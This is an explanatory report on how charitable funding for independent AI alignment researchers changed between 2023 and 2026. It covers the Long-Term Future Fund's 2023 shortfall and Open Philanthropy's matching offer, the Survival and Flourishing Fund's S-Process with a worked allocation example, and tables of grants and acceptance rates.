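# Who funds independent alignment researchers: how the money changed from 2023 to 2026

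## Independent alignment researchers and who paid them before 2023

AI alignment is research on making AI systems, including systems more capable than any in use today, pursue the goals people intend for them. Many alignment researchers draw a salary from an AI company, a university or a non-profit institute. An independent alignment researcher has no employer and usually lives on grants that last from a few months to a year. OpenAI uses "independent" more broadly in *Advancing independent research on AI alignment*, to mean research outside the leading AI companies, including research by salaried academics.

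The grants come from a small number of charitable funders, most of them connected with effective altruism, a movement that tries to do the most good with limited money and time. In 2022, four funders mattered most to researchers without an employer. One collapsed that November, and the other three changed a good deal over the next four years.

### Working without an employer

John Wentworth, who left a job as a data scientist in late 2018, described working as an independent alignment researcher in *How To Get Into Independent Research On Alignment/Agency* (2021). He was 29, expected to make about $90,000 that year and chose his own research questions. Each grant application took him about a day, and he usually heard back in about a month. Independent researchers pick a problem, decide when to abandon it, publish their results (in Wentworth's case mostly on the forum LessWrong) and have to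 explain their choices and results well enough to get more funding.

Wentworth thought alignment suited this arrangement unusually well. Researchers had not agreed on what the central problems were or which concepts would help solve them, so he thought the field needed people who weren't committed to existing groups' plans. But such people have no shared framework and spend much of their time explaining and defending their approach.

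Marius Hobbhahn was more guarded in *Some advice on independent research* (2022). He wrote that someone able to write a good research agenda can often get hired, and that someone who cannot yet get hired will probably struggle alone. He still thought independence made sense when no organisation was working on the topic, which was how he saw Wentworth's case. It could also suit a doctoral student who wants a side project in AI safety, or someone who wants short hours or a particular place to live. Others become independent because the field has more capable applicants than jobs, and they use a grant to build skills until a post comes up. Hobbhahn worried that this would become the standard answer to a shortage of jobs.

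In his unflattering sketch of a typical grant, a newcomer proposes a project that a funder finds plausible, and the first weeks go well. Then the obstacles turn out to be bigger than they looked, and the researcher scales the project back twice. When the grant runs out, the researcher posts an unfinished write-up, gets some kind comments and moves on.

Funding also affects who tries to do alignment research. In *I'm leaving AI alignment*, rmoehn looked back on a four-year attempt to enter the field and named funding as the main requirement. The forum post *Grantees* asked whether grants were a viable option for people in mid-career who want a stable home to raise children.

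### What a grant pays for

Wentworth considered the Long-Term Future Fund (LTFF), which had made small grants since 2017, the best funder for independent alignment research. The fund's payout report for January 2022 to April 2023, *April 2023* by Bergal, Zhang and colleagues (2023), lists what most of the money was for. A typical grant mainly paid a stipend for a stated number of months. Some also covered computing, equipment or travel, and a few covered only those.

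| Recipient | Purpose | Months | Award | Per month |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Iván Godoy | Learning and research, and starting a group in Buenos Aires | 6 | $6,000 | $1,000 |
| Tamsin Leake | Research on formal alignment | 6 | $30,000 | $5,000 |
| Rusheb Shah | Learning technical AI safety | 6 | $50,000 | $8,333 |
| Paul Bricman | Stipend and computing for research on debate between AI systems | 12 | $50,182 | $4,182 |
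| John Wentworth | Research on abstraction | 12 | $180,000 | $15,000 |
| Andrei Alexandru | Computing costs only | not stated | $11,300 | n/a |

Location probably explains part of the spread, because the fund's managers often started from local industry pay. They estimated what the applicant would earn for similar work in a company and compared the request with 70% of that figure. They granted requests that were close to it and considered changing the others, though they cut high requests more readily than they raised low ones. They wanted to pay enough to keep good researchers from leaving for industry, but not so much that the grants attracted people looking for easy money.

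An LTFF stipend was worth less than a salary of the same size because the fund provided no health insurance, office or support staff, and self-employed people pay taxes that an employer would otherwise cover. Oliver Habryka, one of the fund's managers, thought self-employed pay should be 20–40% higher for these reasons. For someone who could earn $150,000 in industry, 70% of that salary is $105,000. If a manager also applied Habryka's increase, the grant would be between $126,000 and $147,000, which is close to the industry salary but worth a good deal less after those extra expenses.

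### From donor to researcher

Donors gave money to a fund, the fund assigned each application to a fund manager, and the manager's recommendation led to a payment to the researcher. At the LTFF, which was housed within EA Funds, the manager reviewed the applicant's budget. The fund's chair, Asya Bergal, and the director of EA Funds, Caleb Parikh, then checked the size of the grant. The median applicant waited 29 days for a response.

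EA Funds' fiscal sponsor was Effective Ventures, a pair of charities in Britain and the United States. A fiscal sponsor is a registered charity that receives and administers money for a person or project that is not itself a charity, so anyone who gave to the LTFF was legally giving to Effective Ventures.

Donors can also add a delay at the start of the chain by giving through a donor-advised fund, which is an account at a charity. The gift is irrevocable, but the donor can recommend grants from the account later, with no fixed date. Someone who put $1 million of shares into such an account in 2021 might not have recommended any grants by 2026. The money would count as donated even though no researcher had received any of it.

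According to Wentworth, Habryka's rough model was that an applicant needed one of three things to persuade a fund manager: an application that showed a real grasp of the alignment problem, which was rare; a reference from someone the managers trusted; or public writing that showed the same grasp. Wentworth advised newcomers to rely on the writing. Habryka wanted applications to be informal and told Wentworth, "I really wish people would just pretend they're writing me an email." The system was quick and required little paperwork, but it favoured people whom the managers or their friends had already read or met.

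### The funders in 2022

Open Philanthropy directed the giving of Dustin Moskovitz, a co-founder of Facebook, and Cari Tuna, mainly through their foundation, Good Ventures. It funded many independent researchers indirectly, by supplying about 45% of the LTFF's funding in 2022. Bergal, the LTFF's chair, also worked for Open Philanthropy. An applicant turned down by one funder could try the other, but the two were not fully independent.

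The Survival and Flourishing Fund organised recommendations for grants funded mainly by Jaan Tallinn, a co-founder of Skype. It used a method called the S-Process, in which software combines the judgements of several evaluators.

The newest and most ambitious funder was the Future Fund, a charitable project of the cryptocurrency exchange FTX and its founder, Sam Bankman-Fried. It opened in February 2022 and planned to give away at least $100 million that year, and possibly $1 billion, according to The Block's *FTX Foundation's Future Fund team resigns, condemns exchange's behavior*. Part of the money went through regrantors, people who receive a budget from a donor and decide themselves which grants to make. The fund started with 21 regrantors, whose budgets typically ranged from $250,000 to a few million dollars (Future Fund, 2022). One of them read a paper by a law student, Braden Leach,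 and offered to fund him to work on biosecurity policy. The fund approved the grant within 24 hours, in time for Leach to turn down a law firm.

The Future Fund (2022) reported that by mid-June it had made 262 grants and investments worth about $132 million. Little of this went to individuals. About $20 million went to artificial intelligence, and the 119 awards under $50,000 came to only $2 million. Regrantors made 110 of those 119 awards, including $37,500 for Thomas Kwa's research on AI safety and $42,600 for Andi Peng's salary and computing. The fund also received more than 1,700 applications through its open call and funded 4% of them. An independent researcher's main route to Future Fund money was to know a regrantor or have one notice their work.

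### November 2022

FTX failed in the second week of November 2022. The Future Fund's staff resigned in an open letter on 10 November, which Fortune's *Team behind Sam Bankman-Fried charity FTX Future Fund have quit* (2022) reported the next day. Beckstead, Aschenbrenner and colleagues wrote that there were probably "many committed grants that the Future Fund will be unable to honor". People who had planned a year around a promised grant were left without that money, while others had already been paid and did not know whether they ought to keep it.

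Nonlinear, a small non-profit, offered stranded grantees bridge funding of less than $10,000, using money from its own staff and private donors. Open Philanthropy issued a larger call, *Open Phil is seeking applications from grantees impacted by recent events*, for people who had never received their FTX money and for people who wanted to set it aside for FTX's creditors. The call was a simple request for proposals (RFP), in which a funder lists the topics it will consider and invites applications only on those. Its topics were AI risk, biosecurity and building the community of longtermists, people who give special weight to humanity's long-run future.

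Open Philanthropy also paused most new longtermist commitments. It gave its reasons in *Some comments on recent FTX-related events*: many more projects would now turn to it for funding, a fall in the stock market had reduced its capital, and the field was still growing. It would have to raise its funding bar, the lowest expected value per dollar at which a funder will make a grant.

Open Philanthropy's *We're no longer "pausing most new longtermist funding commitments"*, published in early 2023, explains how it set the new bar. Staff ranked nearly all the longtermist grants of the previous 18 months, along with some that FTX-linked funders had made, and divided the list into tiers. Then they worked out a yearly budget that would use up the available capital over 20 to 50 years, and went down the tiers until the spending looked right. They decided to fund everything in the top four tiers,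 and the fifth under certain conditions. About 40% of Open Philanthropy's own longtermist spending over those 18 months would have fallen in the top four tiers, and about 70% in the top five. Its best single estimate was that 55% would still qualify.

So whether a project was funded depended on the budget and the other applicants as well as on the work. A project good enough in the spring of 2022 could be rejected a year later without having changed. Open Philanthropy made the same point about its own past grants, though it expected its total longtermist spending to hold steady or rise. The LTFF also raised its bar at the end of 2022, and 28% of the grants it had made earlier that year would not have met the new one.

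### What the Long-Term Future Fund paid out

The LTFF's report covers the sixteen months around the collapse and is the best baseline for what came later, starting with the fund's own shortage of money in 2023. Bergal and colleagues counted 327 grants paid. The managers recommended $13.0 million and paid out $12.16 million, though the report opens with an unexplained third total of $12.6 million. The average payment was about $37,000, but the 327 grants include some to organisations, biosecurity projects and local meetups, so they are not a count of independent alignment researchers.

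The fund accepted 37.4% of all applications. It desk-rejected about a quarter, refusing them at first reading without a full evaluation, and accepted 50.0% of the rest. The 37.4% rate is the better guide to an applicant's chances before applying, but even it may be too high. At that rate, the fund's 327 grants correspond to roughly 870 applications, whereas Bergal's monthly averages imply that nearly 1,200 arrived over the period. Withdrawn and undecided applications might explain the difference.

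The managers approved $220,000 for Alexander Turner to spend a year studying how training shapes an AI system's values, the largest award to a single alignment researcher for which they published their reasons. They had not yet paid it when the report came out. Habryka, who evaluated the grant, disagreed strongly with Turner's choice of direction but thought the fund's grants to him were probably among its best in recent years. Turner had repeatedly got more out of an approach than Habryka expected, and Habryka thought it especially important to reward work that showed he himself had been partly wrong.

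Habryka had less evidence for judging the work of Vanessa Kosoy, who received $100,000 to cover half her stipend for two years of mathematical work on alignment. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a non-profit, paid the other half. Habryka had engaged little with her main research programme and had found nobody else who could explain it to him simply, so he relied on good references and her contributions to other discussions.

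Joseph Bloom, a newer researcher, got $50,000 for six months to study the inner workings of decision transformers, neural networks that learn to choose actions. Thomas Larsen, the manager in this case, liked Bloom's first results and had received a strong reference for him from a training course. Larsen believed people generally get more done inside an organisation than alone, so he urged Bloom to apply for jobs at AI safety groups. He still recommended the grant because he thought those jobs were so competitive that Bloom would probably not get one.

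## The Long-Term Future Fund runs short, 2023

For most of 2022 the LTFF had more money than good projects to fund, and Linchuan Zhang, who became a fund manager that January, told prospective applicants so. Bergal and colleagues reported that the fund had been spending about $1 million a month and had $992,870 left on 3 July 2023. Until they knew how much they could raise, the managers that summer held back roughly the bottom 40% of the grants they had judged good enough to fund.

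Some applicants did not know that they were waiting for a fundraising drive. One person who had applied at the end of April wrote that they had sent two emails over four months and received neither a decision nor a reply. A manager apologised. Applicants without a salary have to decide during a wait like this whether to take other work.

### Fewer donations and better applications

On 29 August, Zhang and Caleb Parikh, the director of EA Funds, made a public appeal under their forum names, *LTFF and EAIF are unusually funding-constrained right now* (Linch and calebp, 2023). They wrote that the LTFF had received $7.4 million in 2022, 40% of it from Open Philanthropy (Bergal's report says about 45%). On their figures, other donors gave about $4.4 million, or $370,000 a month. By mid-2023, donations were only $100,000 to $120,000 a month. They guessed at two causes: the FTX collapse had left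 other longtermist organisations with gaps to fill, often from the same donors, and technology shares and cryptocurrencies had done badly.

The fund had also been spending more than it took in. The appeal's figure of $12 million for 2022 grants is probably too high, since Bergal and colleagues counted $12.16 million over sixteen months. But even the $9.1 million the managers reported for March 2022 to March 2023 is well above the $7.4 million it took in. The fund would have needed new money even if donations had held steady.

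Meanwhile, applications rose from 35 a month in late 2021 to 69 a month in 2022 and 90 a month in early 2023. Oliver Habryka thought many of the new applications were better than usual, especially those from people finishing SERI MATS, an eight-week programme that pairs aspiring alignment researchers with mentors. These applicants wanted to continue projects they had begun there and needed an answer quickly. The LTFF had helped create this demand by giving the programme $316,000 in June 2022.

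Another manager, Lawrence Chan, wanted to fund between a third and a half of a batch of AI safety applications he had assessed, and thought the fund could use another $2 million to $3 million. Habryka said the next $1.3 million would fund some of the best grant opportunities he had seen as a grantmaker. But he had reservations about the fund's future and was unsure how much good anything beyond about $2 million would do, though the appeal asked for more.

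### Separating from Open Philanthropy

Open Philanthropy supported EA Funds with fixed grants until that summer. It recommended $3.15 million in February 2023, and Good Ventures' *Effective Altruism Funds — Regranting and Operations Support (May 2023)* (2023) records another $3.37 million. Both sums covered running costs and grants made by the LTFF and its sister fund, the EA Infrastructure Fund, which pays for building the effective altruism community.

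At the start of August, *EA Funds organisational update* (2023) announced that a temporary match would replace the fixed grants. For six months, Open Philanthropy would give $2 for every $1 from other donors, up to $3.5 million for each of the two funds. Asya Bergal would also step down as chair of the LTFF, and Max Daniel as chair of the Infrastructure Fund. Both worked at Open Philanthropy, where Claire Zabel supervised them. Zabel sat on the board of Effective Ventures in Britain and regularly advised the head of EA Funds.

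Open Philanthropy's staff had proposed the separation earlier in the year. EA Funds' leadership liked the idea because small projects would depend less on a single funder and could disagree with Open Philanthropy more freely. Some fund managers had also been deferring to Open Philanthropy more than its own grantmaker thought necessary. Donors would benefit too. Under the old arrangement, an extra dollar raised from the public could lead Open Philanthropy to give a dollar less, so the donor might in effect have been funding something else in Open Philanthropy's portfolio.

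Zabel wrote that Open Philanthropy wanted other grantmakers in the field in case it had blind spots, but wanted to save its money for the projects it thought best. She told donors not to read the match as a strong endorsement. Each organisation also wanted some protection from the other's mistakes. Open Philanthropy refused to match anyone who gave the two funds more than $5 million a year, or who seemed to give the wider field more than $20 million a year, because the funds would still have depended on a few large donors.

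Michael St Jules, commenting on the appeal, suspected a less friendly motive for the match, which he compared to the large final grant with which Open Philanthropy had ended its work on criminal justice reform. He suggested that the LTFF might no longer meet Open Philanthropy's higher bar, or that Open Philanthropy might prefer to choose the grants itself. Parikh, by contrast, took the match as some evidence that Open Philanthropy thought donating to the funds was better than its other uses for the money. Zabel's statement partly supports St Jules's view. She thought the funds had often found valuable projects that Open Philanthropy had missed, but she stressed that this was a judgement about the past and promised nothing after six months.

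### The arithmetic of the appeal

The managers thought they could spend $1 million a month on grants above the bar they had set after FTX collapsed. The six-month target was $6.2 million, including $200,000 for the LTFF's share of EA Funds' running costs. Based on past trends, Parikh expected donors to give about $0.7 million. The match would raise that to $2.1 million, leaving a gap of $4.1 million.

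Open Philanthropy would reach its $3.5 million limit once donors had given $1.75 million. Up to that point each donated dollar brought the fund $3, and afterwards it brought only $1. Donors therefore had to give $2.7 million in all:

| | From donors | From the match | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Expected without an appeal | $0.70M | $1.40M | $2.10M |
| Further donations up to the limit | $1.05M | $2.10M | $3.15M |
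| Further donations beyond the limit | $0.95M | $0 | $0.95M |
| Target | $2.70M | $3.50M | $6.20M |

In its announcement at the start of August, the fund had asked for less, $1.27 million on top of the $0.72 million it expected. But fully matching that total would have cost Open Philanthropy almost $4 million, about half a million more than it had offered.

Open Philanthropy would otherwise have spent the matching money on other longtermist grants, so the match did not simply triple the good a donor could do. Zhang explained in the comments how a donor might allow for this. If the donor thinks a dollar does *v* times as much good with Open Philanthropy as with the LTFF, then by that estimate a matched gift of $1 does as much good as an unmatched gift of 1 + 2(1 − *v*) dollars. That comes to $1.20 if *v* is 0.9 and $2.80 if *v* is 0.1.

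Some potential donors had a different worry, that AI safety funding sped up the development of more capable AI. One of them, a LessWrong user called sapphire, would otherwise have sent $300,000 to $400,000 that day, or about three months' income at the rate donations were then arriving. Several fund managers replied, but they could not promise that everything they funded would do more good than harm.

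### Which grants each budget would buy

*What Does a Marginal Grant at LTFF Look Like?* (Zhang and Parikh, 2023) showed donors which grants the fund would make at different budgets. Each application went to one manager, who scored it from −5 to +5, and other managers could add their own scores. The fund made the grant if the average score was above its bar. The bar was 2.0 until November 2022, 2.5 from then until July 2023, and 2.9 in August.

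Parikh ranked six months of applications by average score and added up their costs, starting with the highest-scored. He and Zhang then picked applications at random from each budget level, and Zhang altered and blended them into fictional examples. The table gives some of these examples. Each row lists grants that the fund could make only if it raised more than the amount in the row above.

| Six-month budget | Bar | Examples of what the extra money would buy |
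|---|---|---|
| $100,000 | not stated | A year of independent research for a highly recommended computer science PhD living somewhere cheap ($55,000) |
| $1M | above 2.9 | A year for a machine learning PhD to develop a new way of interpreting AI systems ($120,000); four months for a physics PhD student moving into AI safety ($7,500) |
| $5M | 2.5 | Nine months for a recent master's graduate to work on safety evaluations with a senior researcher ($75,000) |
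| $7.5M | 2.0 | A year for a computer science PhD to try a more theoretical kind of alignment research, after an earlier training grant had led to little ($85,000) |
| $10M | lower than ever before | Six months for a junior software engineer to continue alignment research at a well-known institution ($40,000) |

With only its reserves and firm promises, the fund could afford roughly the $1 million level. At that level, the researcher with a machine learning PhD and her own plan would still get her grant, but the master's graduate with a senior collaborator might not. The managers thought the $100,000 level was unrealistic because many of them would probably have quit if funding fell that low.

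Zhang also described a typical borderline applicant as a student or recent graduate of a leading university who wants six to twelve months' pay for a project that excites their mentor but not the fund's managers. He thought the median application from this group would have passed the bar used before November 2022 and fallen slightly short of the next one. By August 2023, when the bar was 2.9, it would have fallen well short. Many people first try independent research on these grants, so the higher bar hurt beginners most.

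The scores were rough because managers mostly tried to work out whether an application would clear the bar, and scored it less carefully when the answer was obvious. Keeping the old bar of 2.0 would have cost more in 2023 than in 2022. The fund had never spent $7.5 million in six months under that bar, because too few applications had met it.

### Was money really the problem?

John Wentworth, whose grant came from the LTFF, wrote in July 2023 that alignment grantmakers in general were now short of money. He said that for years they had told him they lacked good people and projects to fund, and that this had reversed in the past month or two. He was not a grantmaker and relied mostly on word of mouth, including reports that a new programme, Lightspeed Grants, had received far more promising applications than it could fund.

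Several commenters agreed, and one thought the shortage began when FTX collapsed. Another had asked Open Philanthropy staff at a conference, who said they had too few people qualified to assess AI safety grants. Someone else found that hard to reconcile with Open Philanthropy's decision to raise its bar for grants after FTX's collapse.

According to one commenter, Open Philanthropy made 53 AI safety grants in 2022, averaging about $1.3 million, while the LTFF made 135, averaging $38,000. Judging a small grant can take about as much work as judging a large one, so a funder with few staff can give out far more money by funding established organisations. The commenter concluded that money was scarcer for individuals and small projects than for organisations.

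The LTFF's own position fits that conclusion, since its managers had already assessed the grants they put on hold and were short of money, not time. But the same commenter put Open Philanthropy's spending on AI safety in 2022 at more than $70 million, many times the LTFF's $4.1 million gap. Open Philanthropy could have filled the gap but chose to make the fund look for other donors, and that choice caused at least some of the shortage for independent researchers.

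The commenters also argued about whether governments should fund alignment research. Wentworth said he would rather have no funding than public funding. He thought politicians could not judge the work and would defer to whoever passed for an expert. Weak research would then crowd out good research, because alignment has nothing like a clinical trial to show which ideas work. His critics answered that private grantmakers rarely looked closely at technical details either. One said that France's many publicly funded permanent posts had helped its mathematicians win 13 of 66 Fields Medals.

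### What a delay would cost

When a donor asked how urgently the LTFF needed money, Parikh guessed that $100 now would be as useful to the fund as $140 in three months, or about $350 in six months, after the match had ended. Most of the six-month difference comes from the match, which turns $100 into $300. Without the match, the premium for giving six months earlier is only about 17%, less than half the 40% premium he put on three months. He called both numbers gut impressions, and he expected donations to pick up in December.

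Tyler Maule, another commenter, doubted that the premium could be so high. If it were, he argued, the fund should borrow against the donations it expected. He offered to donate to the LTFF immediately if it would give 120% of that amount to EA Funds' animal welfare fund in December. Zhang welcomed the offer as a fallback but was wary of counting on money that nobody had promised.

Maule also suggested giving researchers half of what they had asked for and topping it up three months later. One of the fund's managers replied that twelve-month grants were already hard on independent researchers, and that with three-month grants many would spend much of their time looking for jobs and some would leave for universities or companies. A donor answered that funding 14 researchers imperfectly still seemed better than funding 10 properly. The manager doubted that the extra money would turn up, and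 said the fund could support grants only with money it had, not with money a donor was thinking of giving.

This argument was about who should bear the uncertainty about future donations. Paying in instalments would have passed some of it to each researcher. The fund instead paid in full, which gave the successful applicants some security but left the others without a grant.

### What donors gave and researchers received

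On 13 September, two weeks after the appeal, Zhang reported that the LTFF had raised about $1.1 million, counting only money in the bank and very reliable promises. The match brought the total to $3.3 million, or about $550,000 a month for six months. He no longer thought the fund was *very* short of money for that period, though it was still $450,000 a month below its target. It could now pay for everything at the $1 million level and about half of what the $5 million level would add.

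Linch (2023) announced in an update on 21 December that donations to the LTFF had used up the whole match. Donors must therefore have given at least $1.75 million. That sum plus Open Philanthropy's $3.5 million makes $5.25 million, about 85% of the target. The Infrastructure Fund had earned only $1.3 million of its match by then. Good Ventures' *Regranting and Operations Support (December 2023)* lists two grants to EA Funds totaling $5,026,513. This is close to the two funds' combined matches and may include them, although the notice does not mention a match.

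Researchers received the money more slowly than the appeal had planned. The payout report for the next eleven months, by Zhang, Parikh and colleagues (2024), *May 2023 to March 2024*, can be set beside Bergal's:

| | January 2022 to April 2023 | May 2023 to March 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| Paid out | $12.16M | $5.36M |
| Paid out per month | $760,000 | $488,000 |
| Grants paid | 327 | 141 |
| Grants paid per month | 20 | 13 |
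| Average grant | $37,000 | $38,000 |
| Accepted, all applications | 37.4% | 19.3% |
| Accepted, without desk rejections | 50.0% | 23.7% |

The average grant hardly changed, so the fund saved money by supporting fewer people. The acceptance rate fell by about half. Zhang attributed this partly to the higher bar and partly to more spam, but spam cannot explain most of the drop, because the rate fell just as sharply excluding desk rejections. The fund recommended $6.29 million in grants over the eleven months, about $930,000 more than it paid out.

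Independent researchers still got grants. Logan Smith had been receiving $40,000 every six months for two years, and he and his collaborators found a way to pick out interpretable features inside language models. Anthropic published similar work at around the same time. Zhang counted the two efforts among the most meaningful advances in AI safety that year, though a senior researcher who read a draft of the report thought Anthropic's was much more valuable. Zhang believed Anthropic later hired some of the independent researchers the LTFF had funded in this area. As more money and jobs became available for this work, the fund's managers raised their bar for such proposals to encourage other kinds of research.

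At the low end, Joshua Clymer received $1,500 to rent computing power for his first technical project. He tested whether AI systems that learn to follow instructions on easy tasks also follow them on hard ones, and found that they often do not.

One manager's enthusiasm could still get a grant approved. Two managers doubted that a $99,330 proposal to maintain websites for the AI safety community met the fund's bar, but the manager in charge of it strongly disagreed, and the proposal passed a vote. The fund generally favored projects that one manager loved and the others felt neutral about over projects that everyone mildly liked.

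By the spring of 2024, according to Zhang and colleagues, the fund's bar for grants had fallen from its peak in about September 2023 to roughly its early 2023 level. It was still higher than before FTX collapsed, so the typical beginner in Zhang's example would probably still not have received a grant.

EA Funds does not seem to have published acceptance rates for the period after March 2024, so it is harder to say what happened next. That December, Linch (2024) argued in *A Qualitative Case for LTFF* that the fund needed "well over $1M annually" to do its job properly. This was a minimum, not a target, but the 2023 appeal was for about that much every month. Open Philanthropy kept paying some of the overheads. Good Ventures' *EA Funds — Operating Expenses (2025)* (2025) lists $602,000, mainly for the salaries of operations and grant logistics staff. EA Funds paused its grantmaking in June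 and July 2025.

When the LTFF closed in August 2026, it still had about $3.7 million, according to *Closing the LTFF, Spending Down Funds, and a New AI Fund* (2026). That would have covered seven or eight months of grants at the 2023–24 pace, whereas in July 2023 the fund had enough for one month. By the end, cash was probably no longer the main limit on its grants to researchers.

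## Jaan Tallinn's money and regranting, 2023 to 2026

Jaan Tallinn's giving was growing in 2023 while the LTFF was running short of money. A round of grants in the first half of that year was expected to total $10 million but came to $21 million, according to the Survival and Flourishing Fund's *SFF Grant & Application Announcements*. That was more than the LTFF paid out in total between January 2022 and March 2024.

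The Survival and Flourishing Fund (SFF) recommends grants for Tallinn or another donor to make. A few of the recommendations it announces can fall through if the payment is too difficult to arrange. Most of the money goes to organisations. The share going to people without an organisation has changed sharply from round to round, partly because of how SFF chooses what to recommend.

### How the S-Process works

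The Survival and Flourishing Fund (SFF) accepts applications all year through a single form. The form is also a request for a speculation grant, a fast grant that one trusted person, called a speculator, can make before the full round. An application normally enters the full round by receiving one of these grants, and SFF told applicants in 2026 that over 95% of the applications evaluated in past rounds had received one. An evaluator can also admit an application directly but rarely does.

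SFF and the funder then invite a panel of evaluators, called recommenders. The panel had six members in the second half of 2023 and twelve in each of the next two years. For each application they assess, recommenders enter a marginal value function, which is their estimate of how much good each additional dollar would do. The first $50,000 might let a researcher work for most of a year, while the fifth $50,000 might pay for things the project hardly needs. The recommenders meet several times, vote on which applications to discuss, and revise their functions as they go.

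The funder rates the recommenders in much the same way, by stating how much he values letting each of them direct another dollar. Software combines the two sets of functions. The recommenders take turns, and at each turn the software allocates some money to the application that recommender values most at that point (Survival and Flourishing Fund, 2023). The funder can adjust or ignore the results. In 2023 Tallinn gave $1 million to Max Tegmark's group at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, for which the process had recommended $223,000.

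A full round takes six to eight months. Most successful applicants get a speculation grant within a month of its approval, and SFF later counts it against the round's recommendation. Applicants receive the difference if the recommendation is larger, and keep the full speculation grant if it is smaller.

### An example with two recommenders

Suppose Tallinn wants to give away $300,000 and trusts two recommenders, Ana and Ben, equally. The applicants are an established organisation, a training programme and a lone researcher with an unusual idea. The table shows how much Ana and Ben each value every additional $50,000 given to an applicant.

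| Recommender and applicant | First $50,000 | Second | Third | Fourth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ana: organisation | 10 | 9 | 7 | 6 |
| Ana: training programme | 8 | 6 | 3 | 1 |
| Ana: researcher | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Ben: organisation | 8 | 7 | 5 | 4 |
| Ben: training programme | 7 | 6 | 2 | 1 |
| Ben: researcher | 9 | 8 | 2 | 0 |

Ana goes first and gives $50,000 to the organisation. Ben gives $50,000 to the researcher. Their best remaining choices are the same applicants, so Ana gives the organisation a second $50,000, which she values at 9, and Ben gives the researcher a second $50,000, which he values at 8. Ana then gives the training programme its first $50,000, because she values that at 8 and a third $50,000 for the organisation at only 7. Ben sees little use in giving the researcher more, so he gives the training programme its second $50,000. Each applicant ends up with $100,000.

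If the software had averaged the two sets of scores, the organisation would have received $200,000, the training programme $100,000 and the researcher nothing. Ana's 0 and Ben's 9 for the researcher would have averaged 4.5, lower than the average score of every grant the budget could cover.

The researcher's funding depends more on whether Ben is on the panel than on how much Tallinn trusts him. If Tallinn let Ana direct $200,000 and Ben only $100,000, Ben would still give his whole share to the researcher. But if someone who agreed with Ana took Ben's place the next year, the same application would get nothing.

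SFF intends this, since it wants to fund projects that "at least one Recommender is excited to fund". It marks a grant with an asterisk when a recommender wants to disown it publicly. In 2024 the Charter Cities Institute received a $119,000 grant marked with two asterisks. Since that year SFF has also used a simulated recommender that averages all the recommenders' functions, but this simulated recommender has directed only about a tenth of the money.

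### Lightspeed Grants and the second half of 2023

Individuals did best in the second half of 2023, thanks to a separate programme, Lightspeed Grants. Lightcone Infrastructure, the non-profit that runs the forum LessWrong, organised it, and Tallinn was its largest funder. Lightspeed had its own recommenders and settled its grants before SFF did, so that SFF could avoid giving too much to anyone who had applied to both. In 2026 Lightcone adapted the S-Process for its own platform, Lightcone Commons.

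The Survival and Flourishing Fund put the combined total at $21.29 million, including $9.62 million from Lightspeed. The S-Process alone recommended $9.16 million, near the bottom of the expected range of $9 million to $21 million.

The announcement lists 51 Lightspeed awards under a person's name, worth about $3.9 million. Judging by their titles, about 25 were for technical alignment research or training for it. Those totaled roughly $2.0 million, with a median of $60,000, and ranged from $1,000 for interpretability tools to $269,200 for a project on the theory of cognition. James Payor received $266,000 for alignment research. Bloom received $52,000 to study "trajectory models", and is presumably the Joseph Bloom whom the LTFF had paid to study decision transformers.

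Some of the people named on awards may have had employers, so $2.0 million is probably too high a figure for independent researchers. That is still large compared with the $5.36 million that the LTFF paid for all purposes over eleven months of 2023 and early 2024. The S-Process itself recommended no grants to named alignment researchers that round, apart from Tegmark's university group. It did recommend $564,000 for the LTFF, on top of $197,659 from Lightspeed, so some of Tallinn's money went to individuals through that fund.

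### The rounds of 2024 and 2025

Lightspeed does not appear in SFF's later rounds. SFF added two panels of three recommenders each in its place, alongside a main panel of six. Recommenders on the Freedom Track look for projects that protect liberties such as free speech from concentrated power, and those on the Fairness Track look for projects that spread the benefits of AI and control over it more widely. Recommenders on every track can support any eligible application.

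The 2024 round totaled $19.86 million, above the estimate of $5 million to $15 million. The Survival and Flourishing Fund's *SFF-2024 S-Process Recommendations Announcement* (2024) lists only one grant for alignment research under a researcher's name, $103,000 for Eisenstat Research Directions. All of it came from the Freedom Track and none from the main panel, which had twice as many members and more than three times as much money.

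SFF also recommended $530,000 that year for the AI Risk Mitigation Fund, which makes small grants for AI safety. A new Initiative Committee began making grants too, but it takes no applications, so a researcher its members have never heard of has little chance of getting one. The committee's 2024 grants on SFF's list total about $16.6 million. They include an unconditional gift of $200,000 to the writer Zvi Mowshowitz and $16,000 to top up a scholarship for Haydn Belfield, who works on the governance of dangerous technologies. Each man is listed as the recipient, with no charity in between.

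In 2025 the total jumped to $34.33 million, and about 86% of it went to work on AI. The Survival and Flourishing Fund's *SFF-2025 S-Process Recommendations Announcement* (2025) lists four grants for alignment research under a researcher's name: $593,000 for the Eisenstat programme, $258,000 for John Wentworth, $230,000 for David Lorell and $202,000 for Payor. Together they made up 3.7% of the round. Another $140,000 went to the Computational Rational Agents Laboratory, a small group founded by Vanessa Kosoy. The LTFF had once paid half of Kosoy's stipend.

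The Eisenstat programme's recommendation was almost six times as large as the year before, and this time the main panel provided $251,000 of it. The recommendation for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute rose from $54,000 to $1.6 million, nearly all of it from the Freedom Track. Larger requests or better plans may explain part of these increases. New recommenders could also have contributed, since the system is built around individual enthusiasm and most of the recommenders SFF named in 2025 were not on its public list in 2024.

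Speculation grants mattered far more to the three named individuals than to most applicants. Speculators awarded Lorell $130,000, Wentworth $200,000 and Payor $210,000 before the panel finished. Payor's speculation grant was larger than the amount the panel recommended for him, so he was due to keep the $210,000 and get nothing further. Speculation grants made up 77% of the money the three were due to receive, compared with about a fifth in the round as a whole. Many organisations received only $10,000 or $20,000 this way, enough to get them into the round. For a researcher living on grants, the speculator's decision could determine most of a year's income, months before the panel finished.

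SFF also published *Further Funding Opportunities Based on the SFF-2025 S-Process Round* (2025), which lists what its recommenders would have funded with more money than Tallinn provided. Other donors could use the list, but applicants on it had only an endorsement until a donor decided to fund them.

### Paying someone who is not a charity

SFF asks non-profit applicants either to be charities or to have a fiscal sponsor. Lorell is an individual, so his 2025 grant lists Lightcone Infrastructure as the receiving charity, and its stated purpose is "research led by" him. Lightcone has to spend the money on Lorell's research, for instance by paying him.

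Tax law is one reason SFF pays individuals indirectly. SFF keeps a donor-advised fund at the Silicon Valley Community Foundation and processes some grants through other such funds, and the United States taxes payments from these funds to individuals. The Initiative Committee makes its grants through a company, Survival and Flourishing Corp, which helps explain how it could pay Mowshowitz and Belfield directly.

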